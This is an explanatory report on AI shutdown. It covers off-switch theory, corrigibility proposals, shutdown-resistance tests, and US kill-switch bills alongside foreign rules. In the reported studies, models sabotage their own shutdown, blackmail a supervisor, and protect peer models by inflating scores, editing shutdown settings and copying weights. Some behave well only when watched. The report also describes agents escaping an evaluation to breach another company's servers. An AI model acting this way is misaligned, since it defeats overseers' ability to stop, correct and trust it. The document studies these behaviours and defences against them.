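Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions that would give an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, bypassing the person in charge, or switch itself off, which has a payoff of zero. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

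Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with a probability of 0.9, and −20 with a probability of 0.1. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting is worth 2 more than acting, so the robot has a reason to keep the switch working.

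People make mistakes, however. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula that allows for any pattern of errors. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields:

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.1 × *e* × (−20) = 9 − 11*e*

Waiting is better than acting only if 9 − 11*e* is more than 7, so the person's error rate *e* must be below 2/11, or about 0.18. Waiting yields 7.9 if the person errs 10% of the time, but only 5.7 if they err 30% of the time. In the second case, the robot estimates that it would serve the person better by bypassing the switch.

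The robot therefore defers because it is uncertain about what the person wants and regards the person's decision as good evidence. The reason to defer weakens if either condition does. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it should wait only for a person who errs less than 2% of the time. If the switch goes off at random half the time, for example because of lightning, waiting yields half of what acting does, because the halt is unrelated to whether the action is good.

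An agent should sometimes override its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. A different problem arises when staff approve an agent's proposals without reading them. They never block a good action but let every bad one through, so the agent gains nothing by asking. Waiting yields 9 − 2 = 7, the same as acting alone.

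The result depends on strong assumptions. The most important is that the robot aims at the person's good, and nobody knows how to guarantee this in a trained model. The robot also has to describe its proposal honestly, and the person has to understand it. Finally, waiting must not reduce the payoff. If it reduces the payoff by 3, waiting is worth only 6 even with an infallible person, which is less than 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deliberately left out deception, long interactions and groups of people or machines, all of which matter for AI agents.

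### Designs for an agent that accepts a stop

Other researchers have tried to design agents that accept being shut down. Nate Soares and colleagues gave the standard definition of corrigibility in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

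Soares and colleagues tried to modify an agent's goal so that it would allow a shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent may well be harmless, but it has no reason to repair a broken switch, so it does not meet the definition of corrigibility.

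Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed safe interruptibility in 2016. A safely interruptible agent learns as if nobody were going to interrupt it. Without this property, a robot that staff halt whenever it goes near the stairs during training may learn to avoid the staff as well as the stairs, because the halts lower its score. Orseau and Armstrong showed that one common learning method, Q-learning, already has this property, because it values each action by assuming that the best available action will follow, even if staff make the robot do something else. A related method, Sarsa, needs a small change. The result covers only what an agent learns from interruptions. A language model's training data may describe off switches, and the model could infer what a shutdown would do to its task without ever having been shut down.

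In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. In the theorem that Thorstad discusses, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. The agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and will press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after a shutdown.

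Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent could prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when a person asks, either because it respects the person's wishes or because the request is evidence of danger. The agent in the off-switch game stops for the second reason. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button.

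Thornley's own solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences. The agent prefers more bookings to fewer over a run of a given length, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. This differs from indifference, because one extra booking in the short run would lead an indifferent agent to choose it and try to get itself shut down. Thornley's agent would still have no preference after the booking was added, so it has no reason to give anything up to make its run longer or shorter.

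Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way in 2026. The agents collected coins in a small grid, where pressing a button made the game longer. They learned to choose each length about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad points out that such agents can collect fewer coins overall. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers nine, an ordinary agent collects nine every time, while an agent that chooses at random averages five. The random agent also still delays the end of half its games, because there is no penalty for pressing the button.

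A more unusual proposal is to make shutdown the system's main goal. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer suggests putting the AI inside two barriers, with a shutdown button between them. Designers would make the inner barrier just weak enough that any system with worrying abilities could get through it and press the button. A weaker system couldn't reach the button, so it would work on its second goal, helping people.

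Conitzer lists many ways this could go wrong. The system might choose a destructive way of shutting down, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. It might also delay the shutdown to complete its second goal, if its training has taught it to finish everything it is given. Its owners might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner barrier and restarting the system, until they reach a capability they hadn't foreseen.

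All these designs work only if developers can give a system a particular goal or pattern of preferences. Developers shape today's language models through training and written instructions, and can only test afterwards how the models behave.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, ran the best-known tests in 2025. It gave 13 models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer they could operate. Partway through, the model received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. The model could accept this and leave its task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown to carry on. Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the interference worked.

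According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instructions about it. He finds this unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown mattered more.

The results from runs that included an instruction to allow the shutdown are more informative. When Palisade put this instruction in the user's message, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. This fell to 2% when Palisade told it that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

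Palisade generally found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a replication by a participant in an AI safety course, found that the smaller OpenAI model o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of 1,000 runs with the instruction in its system prompt. These results matter because operators usually put their standing rules in the system prompt.

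The replication took a week and covered only o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 22%. This interval overlaps with Palisade's, which is 20.9% to 26.1%, so the results are compatible.

Palisade Research later moved the test to a physical robot in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*. A language model controlled a robot dog that patrolled a room with a shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown made this less common in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it.

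### Ambiguous instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, built a similar test to find out why models resist shutdown. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity?* (2025), they argue that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and that it was unclear which took priority. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version of the test.

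| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that the shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted everything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work or hand in answers early, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Because Palisade's measure is narrower, the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

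The last two rows are the best evidence against a survival drive. A model that valued its own existence should resist most when about to be wiped and replaced, and should resist shutdown as much after the task as before it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. By the rule of three, the rate of non-compliance is below about 0.6% for these models and 0.3% for Gemini, but only in this test.

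Another possible explanation is that Gemini took the shutdown message to be part of the real puzzle. Its written reasoning raised this possibility in a third of the runs where it didn't comply at once. With a simple instruction to allow the shutdown, there were fewer such runs, but the share rose to 89%. In a discussion of the study, a critic compared the situation to a maths quiz where it would be strange to hide your pen after being told to hand it over when asked. One of the researchers thought an escape room was a better comparison, because players may take a warning that the game will end early as another puzzle to solve.

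Palisade's researchers accept much of this. They agree that something like a drive to complete the task explains much of the resistance, and say they never attributed it to a general wish to survive. But they point out that the instruction to put shutdown above everything else didn't eliminate resistance in every model they tested. They also argue that enough searching can turn up wording that removes almost any unwanted behaviour. It therefore matters how long researchers searched for each result. Palisade says it first saw the resistance on about its second attempt.

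In the BlueDot replication, o4-mini never resisted shutdown in 100 runs with the clarified wording. The DeepMind explanation therefore seems largely right for this test, with Grok 4 as a partial exception. This gives operators only limited reassurance, because an agent that keeps running to finish its task does the same damage as one that keeps running to survive. Operators could take the simple precaution of telling every agent that a shutdown order comes before its task and explaining how to comply.

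### Models that protect other models

Palisade's tests concern a model's own shutdown. In 2026, researchers from two Californian universities tested whether models would protect each other, a behavior they call peer preservation. The abstract of their paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, reports that all eight models it lists, from American and Chinese developers, did so.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a set-up in which a model working at a fictional company had to assess a second model or manage the files that held its weights. If it did the job properly, the second model would be shut down. The prompt neither asked the model to prevent this nor stressed the importance of completing the task. The model learned about its past work with the second model from documents it came across.

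Some models inflated the second model's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. Others edited the settings that controlled the shutdown, or copied the weights to another server. Some graded honestly only when they believed people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process.

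Models also treated their own shutdown differently when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another model, compared with 1% when it didn't.

A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), covered five of the models. It confirmed that models protect each other and mostly confirmed that they protect trusted partners more, but it did not confirm the original rates. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged set-up. Google may have altered the model in the meantime. If so, an operator's test results could become invalid even if the operator changes nothing.

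The replication also replaced the second model with a human employee who would be fired after a bad assessment. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as they had protected another AI, which makes loyalty among AI systems an unlikely explanation. The models may instead be overgeneralizing a lesson about not harming others. The original researchers considered this explanation, along with role-playing and patterns in the training data.

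More reasoning effort made Gemini 3 Flash protect its partner more often and GPT-5.2 less often. Further training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. In one small open model, the combined rate of all four kinds of misbehaviour was 16.3 points after the first stage of post-training and 15.1 in the finished model. Copying of weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, but behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7 to 5.0, so tracking only the copying would have made training look much more effective than it was.

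### Behaviour in a test and stable aims

Developers' own tests have produced mixed results. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude 4 read fictional e-mails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic found that most of the models it tested resorted to blackmail even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement model had the same aims. But according to Kahn, Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that such behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. Without such language, which companies rarely use in their own prompts, the risk fell to almost nothing. The two companies used different scenarios, which may explain part of the disagreement.

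A stable aim to avoid shutdown would persist when the wording, the task or the apparent audience changed. In Palisade's test, resistance mostly disappears with clearer wording, and in DeepMind's version it disappears once the task is over. Peer preservation is harder to explain by the wording or the task, because nobody gave the models a goal that it served. But its rate varies with the model version and the amount of reasoning, so it doesn't look like the result of a single fixed aim either.

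Tests can also underestimate resistance, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in a real job. Lee and colleagues note that Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos found signs that the model recognised shutdown scenarios as tests without saying so. If such a model doesn't resist shutdown in a test, that is only weak evidence that it wouldn't resist in a real job. The published studies also don't cover OpenAI's Astra, which is more capable than the OpenAI models they do cover.

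People disagree about whether an AI system needs a stable goal to be dangerous. In the discussion of the DeepMind study, one of the researchers distinguishes a model that resists shutdown because of its current task from one that has acquired a lasting goal of its own. He thinks the first case is manageable, since a developer can tell the model that accepting shutdown always comes first. A critic replies that a capable agent doesn't need a lasting goal, because it could work out anew in every task that shutdown would get in the way, and could also identify other obstacles that nobody had thought to mention in the instructions.

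The critic's point seems sound for operators, and the July 2026 intrusion supports it. Perez quotes an outside investigation which found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand the program that scored their work. Apparently, a strong drive to complete a task was enough for them to get around the containment, without any wish to survive. Instructing a system to accept shutdown is still worthwhile, because it works most of the time in tests and takes almost no effort.

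### Designing for an agent that doesn't cooperate

An operator needs to build a shutdown switch before this dispute is settled. Suppose the travel agency's supplier runs 1,000 agents and stops them by sending each one an instruction to finish. If 2% of them resist, the rate for o3 in Palisade's test even with an instruction to comply, 20 keep running. If the supplier instead cancels their credentials and ends their processes from a separate system, the number still running doesn't depend on how many would have followed the instruction. The stop texts on web pages that Lee and colleagues tested have the same weakness as the instruction, because they work only if the agent complies.

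The peer-preservation tests show where else an operator might be relying on cooperation without realising it.

| What models did in the tests | What it undermines | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated another model's score | Detection | People recheck a random sample, and the assessing model doesn't know what a low score will trigger |
| Edited the shutdown settings | The switch | No agent's credentials can change those settings |
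| Copied weights to another server | The inventory | Software searches all machines for the checkpoint's hash and logs large transfers |
| Behaved well only when watched | Tests and audits | Checks take place unannounced, during ordinary work |

The first row matters most for companies that use one AI agent to supervise others. If the supervising agent protects the agents it assesses, the person with the authority to stop them gets no alert and won't use the shutdown switch, even if it works perfectly. A supervisor from a different developer wouldn't necessarily solve this, since every model in the original study protected others to some degree. The operator therefore needs at least one source of evidence that no AI agent has assessed, such as the payment firm's log.

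The record of what is running also needs to be independent of the agents. If the harness queries each agent for a list of its sub-agents, an agent trying to finish its task could leave some out. The cluster's list of running processes and the log of newly issued credentials don't depend on the agents' answers, as long as no agent can edit them.

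## Who may order a shutdown, and what must developers be able to do?

Even if a shutdown switch works without the agent's cooperation, somebody must be willing and entitled to use it. In most cases so far, this has been the company running the system. In June 2026 the US government made the decision instead, although Congress had never passed a law on stopping AI systems.

### The June 2026 suspension

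Anthropic had released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Claude Fable 5, with filters, became available to the public on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

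According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Access returned in stages, ending with Fable's worldwide return on 1 July.

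The order was aimed at foreign nationals but affected every user, because a company can block a group only as precisely as its records identify the members. Suppose a service has a million users, 700,000 Americans and 300,000 foreign nationals, and records only the country each one connects from. If that country correctly indicates whether a user is American for 90% of each group, blocking foreign connections would leave 30,000 foreign nationals with access and shut out 70,000 Americans. Leaving those 30,000 with access would violate an order that covers every foreign national, so the company could comply only by cutting off all one million users.

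Better records of users' nationality would let developers narrow such a stop, but checking every user's passport is a heavy burden for one hypothetical order. Passport checks also wouldn't settle the harder cases. If an American company uses an agent to answer its customers, the account identifies the company but not the customers reading the replies. Developers can more easily prepare stops based on categories they already record, such as the account, the model version or the kind of task.

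*AI kill switch bill* reports that an executive order from early June asked companies to voluntarily let officials test their models' hacking abilities up to 30 days before a wider release. Perez adds that it doesn't specify who may order a halt. That month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, which was based only on voluntary agreements.

### Two bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026, members of both parties introduced two bills that would give the government an explicit power to stop advanced AI systems. The table is based on the texts the sponsors posted that month.

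| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA | Secretary of Commerce |
| Systems covered | Developed with computing power worth more than $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Any that has trained, or begun to train, such a model |
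| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| What the order can restrict | Running the system and access to it, among other proportionate measures | Development, deployment and internal use |
| Evidence to preserve | Model weights and telemetry (automatic records of activity) | None named in the emergency provisions |
| Duration | No limit stated | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
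| Review | Petition to the Secretary, and an appeals court | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal court |
| Highest penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day per violation, and up to ten years in prison if wilful |

Of the two bills, only the Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability before an emergency occurs.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

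The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The third ability depends most on the company's records, because the Secretary may name the pattern of use and the company could then have to find every account that matches the Secretary's description.

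The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graded measures, such as throttling, disabling a capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. O'Brien and colleagues proposed similar measures in 2023, and the bill uses their term, "deployment corrections." *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, says developers would have to be able to throttle their systems, but under the bill the Secretary would only have to consider requiring this.

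The bill does not require a company to keep an inventory or practise a shutdown. The travel agency's stop command, which ended all twelve listed copies but missed the thirteenth, might well have satisfied the bill. CISA's standards for shutdown could cover inventories and drills, but they would be voluntary. The binding rules are due 90 days after the bill becomes law, and CISA's standards are due after 180 days.

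The Secretary may issue an order only after a covered incident. One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which don't require any harm, are interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding something from a monitor or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. The bill defines loss of control as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, this definition covers a lot of ordinary misbehaviour, such as a booking agent that steers customers to expensive flights because its training rewarded revenue. The requirement that an order be proportionate would limit the Secretary's response in such cases.

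These incidents count only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two weeks before the bill, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover the incident because it happened during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which hardly describes another company's servers. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still going on.

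Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The attack on Hugging Face was over within three days, so a report filed on the last day would have come too late to stop it. The deadline may suit an investigation, but the government would need another source of information to order a shutdown in time.

Once it receives an order, the company must preserve the weights and telemetry, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other evidence. This requirement is a strength, since OpenAI reported a complete shutdown in July but had missed a checkpoint. The list of evidence to preserve is too short, though. It doesn't explicitly mention the system prompt, the harness or the agents' credentials, and OpenAI's tests suggest that the prompt and harness can greatly change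 how a model behaves. The bill also doesn't require companies to copy a process's memory before they kill it.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system, so no rule entitles a company to resume once it has fixed the fault.

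The fines would burden small companies far more than large ones. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a daily fine of $20 million is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about 15% of its daily revenue to the same fine, and it might pay for a few days while it contests the order.

### The FRONTIER Act

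The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow a shutdown order before any harm occurs. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that there is an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

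This power would cover models that a company only trains or uses internally, which matters because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation. But the harm threshold is high. The agents accessed little customer content at Hugging Face, so the Secretary would have had to show that much worse harm was about to happen. The order also has to name the developer, so no one could have written it before 20 July, because until then nobody knew whose agents they were.

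An order may apply to part of a model's use, including use by "particular persons or categories of persons". The government could therefore issue another order like the one in June, and the company would again need records detailed enough to carry it out.

The bill handles derivative models unusually well. Unless it specifies otherwise, a shutdown order also covers versions that somebody has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. A company therefore needs lineage records to comply. The order also binds anyone who knows about it and acts together with the developer, which might include a cloud company that keeps the model running.

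The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. A final order requires written findings and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after finding that the risk still exists. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. If the developer applies to have an order lifted, the Secretary has 14 days to decide.

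Review is slower, since the developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order and the department then has 30 days to rule. The Secretary bears the burden of proof. Courts may not review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims. A mistaken order could therefore stop a product for up to 45 days and then expire without review by an ordinary court.

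The Secretary could learn of a danger from independent verifiers, private organisations that the largest developers would have to hire. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A new Commerce Department office would license the verifiers. Its other tasks, listed in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, include reviewing incident reports, updating the Act's thresholds and advising on emergency orders. With so much routine work, the office may struggle to assess an unfamiliar model over a weekend.

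### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill was law at the start of December. The Kill Switch Act was with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it in the new session.

The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The original would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. The main change would let stricter state laws stand, though Trahan had published only a summary of the new version,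 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law authorises such action and expressly refers to the Act's emergency provisions. The Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to them, but Congress could fix this with one sentence.

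Democrats won both chambers in November, which makes some AI safety law more likely. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in several areas but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

### Rules in Europe and Asia, and earlier American ones

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or triage emergency patients. It requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. This duty doesn't apply yet. The travel agency's booking agent would probably not count as high-risk, even if it paid many false refunds.

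The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Other articles of the Act require some of what is needed to stop a system. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep these logs for at least six months. The logs will help investigators reconstruct what a system did, but they won't necessarily show how many copies are running. If the organisation using the system has reason to think it presents a risk, the organisation must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

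For general-purpose models, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. This power is the closest to the one in the American bills. But it covers models on the market, so it probably wouldn't apply to a research model that a company only tests internally.

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, according to Perez. China's 2023 rules on generative AI focus on content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and must restrict or end service to users who break the law. Because the model's output triggers the duty to stop, the rule is poorly suited to an agent that damages another company's servers without producing any forbidden text.

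Proposals for a mandatory off-switch predate the 2026 bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", covering training as well as all copies and derivatives under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their use. The US Defense Department adopted a narrower principle in 2020, that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons repeats this principle. The department buys and operates these systems, so it can enforce such a rule by refusing to field them.

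### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. American state laws, for example, require companies to report, assess or disclose risks but give nobody the power to halt a system.

Even among the binding rules, none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. Perez blames this on the image of the kill switch, which makes stopping look like an engineering task. A law also has to settle who may order the stop, what evidence they need, and whose knowledge counts.

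The travel agency's first problem would be coordination. If the government orders the developer to stop the model, the booking agents fail at once, but the payment firm still has refunds in its queue and hasn't been told to hold them. The Kill Switch Act would require the developer to notify operators and users, but the payment firm might be neither, and the Act wouldn't require the agency to pass the warning on.

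The two bills fill different gaps in the existing rules. The Kill Switch Act covers preservation and verification but doesn't address restarting. The FRONTIER Act has detailed rules for lifting an order, but its emergency provisions don't require a developer to preserve evidence or prove that the model has stopped. A law that combined them would still need better rules on coordination.

Perez would require everyone who controls a point where an agentic system can be halted to keep that point working. He would also give authorities an emergency power over infrastructure, such as cloud services, and let regulators and independent evaluators demand the evidence needed for a stop. These proposals would cover many more companies than either bill does, including some that have never trained a model.

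### The dispute over a government power to stop

Lieu argues that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" or resist human intervention, and that the government needs clear authority to shut them down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* reports that his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, wants AI to keep advancing but says people must remain able to control it.

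Developers also have a financial incentive to keep a model running. Halting it loses them revenue immediately, while much of the harm from letting it run may fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. Developers have paused valuable work voluntarily, but one that is short of money or close behind a rival may be less willing to do so.

In June the government stopped a model without a law designed for the purpose, which is perhaps the best argument for passing one. Without such a law, the government can still intervene, but the evidence required, the time limit and the appeal are undefined. A good statute would restrain officials as well as empower them. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this by making its procedure exclusive, but only for action based on imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could avoid the procedure by citing export control again and giving a different reason.

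In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The bills do specify who, but they name different officials. The concern about when a shutdown would be justified seems well founded, given how broadly the Kill Switch Act defines loss of control.

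A government could misuse the power to order shutdowns without issuing an order. If an official can suspend a company's main product, the company will find it hard to refuse a request to delay a release, favour one customer or drop a lawsuit. Court review doesn't help against an unwritten threat. Publicity might, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't require the Secretary to publish any orders except final ones. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

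Officials can also be wrong, and the cost of a mistake depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a suspension costs $100 million a day and would avert $1 billion in damage if the danger is real. By the break-even rule for automatic stops, an order that lasts 45 days is worthwhile only if the danger is at least this likely:

4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 1) ≈ 82%

For a seven-day order, the figure is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1), or about 41%. A risk to people's lives would justify acting on weaker evidence in both cases. But the comparison suggests short orders and quick hearings would make the power more useful, because officials could act while still unsure. A narrower order, such as one that disables only hacking tasks, would have the same effect by reducing the daily cost.

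A government's power to order a shutdown depends on the developer's cooperation, because the government relies mostly on the developer to report where its models run. A developer may confirm in good faith that it has stopped everything and be wrong, so an audit needs outside evidence, such as the cloud provider's list of running jobs.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model, and the company can't shut down those copies even if ordered to. The FRONTIER Act's orders wouldn't bind someone who downloaded the weights and works alone, because that person isn't acting together with the developer. An American order would also have little force against the developers of Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which are quickly catching up with the leading American models.

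Both bills could therefore cover the most capable commercial models, which companies keep on machines they control, but they would do much less about slightly older capabilities that have already spread. Perez's proposed power over infrastructure would cover more, because a cloud company can shut down a rented machine no matter who made the model running on it. It still wouldn't cover copies on private computers.

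## What follows for oversight if detection or shutdown fails?

Laws on stopping AI systems depend on somebody noticing the danger and on the shutdown working. If either fails, people may still be able to limit the damage, but not by shutting the system down in response to an alert.

### Four cases

If the travel agency's booking agent starts paying false refunds, the agency's options depend on whether it notices and whether it can stop every copy of the agent.

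| Case | Example | Oversight that still works | Assumption that has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected and stoppable | The manager sees the refunds and ends every copy | Halting, repairing and restarting the agent | None, if the stop comes in time |
| Detected but not stoppable | Some copies run at another company, which doesn't answer | Warnings, and blocks by the firms the agent deals with | Whoever sees the danger can control the system |
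| Stoppable but undetected | The refunds look normal and nobody checks them | Spending limits, scheduled restarts, random audits, complaints | Harm becomes visible before it is serious |
| Neither | A thief runs a copy of the model in secret | Precautions that people took beforehand | Both of these |

If the agency has detected the problem but can't stop it, other people have to protect themselves. The payment firm can refuse the refunds, much as Hugging Face cut network access and replaced stolen credentials in July 2026 while the agents kept running at OpenAI. This works only if the warning arrives quickly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares several reporting rules. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose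 models allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The July agents gained administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so a report filed at either deadline would have come too late to prevent them from gaining it.

A working shutdown switch is useless if the harm goes undetected, because nobody has a reason to press it. Some measures, such as scheduled restarts, don't need an alert. Suppose one copy of the booking agent reads a misleading message and starts paying €50 an hour in false refunds. If the agency takes nine days to notice, as OpenAI did in July, it loses €10,800. If it restarts every copy from the baseline once a day, the misled copy runs for 12 hours on average and costs €600. Restarting doesn't help if the fault is in the baseline.

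A lack of alerts is also hard to interpret. Perez points out that a more capable system may be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, and may avoid only that. Recorded incidents could then fall while the danger stayed the same.

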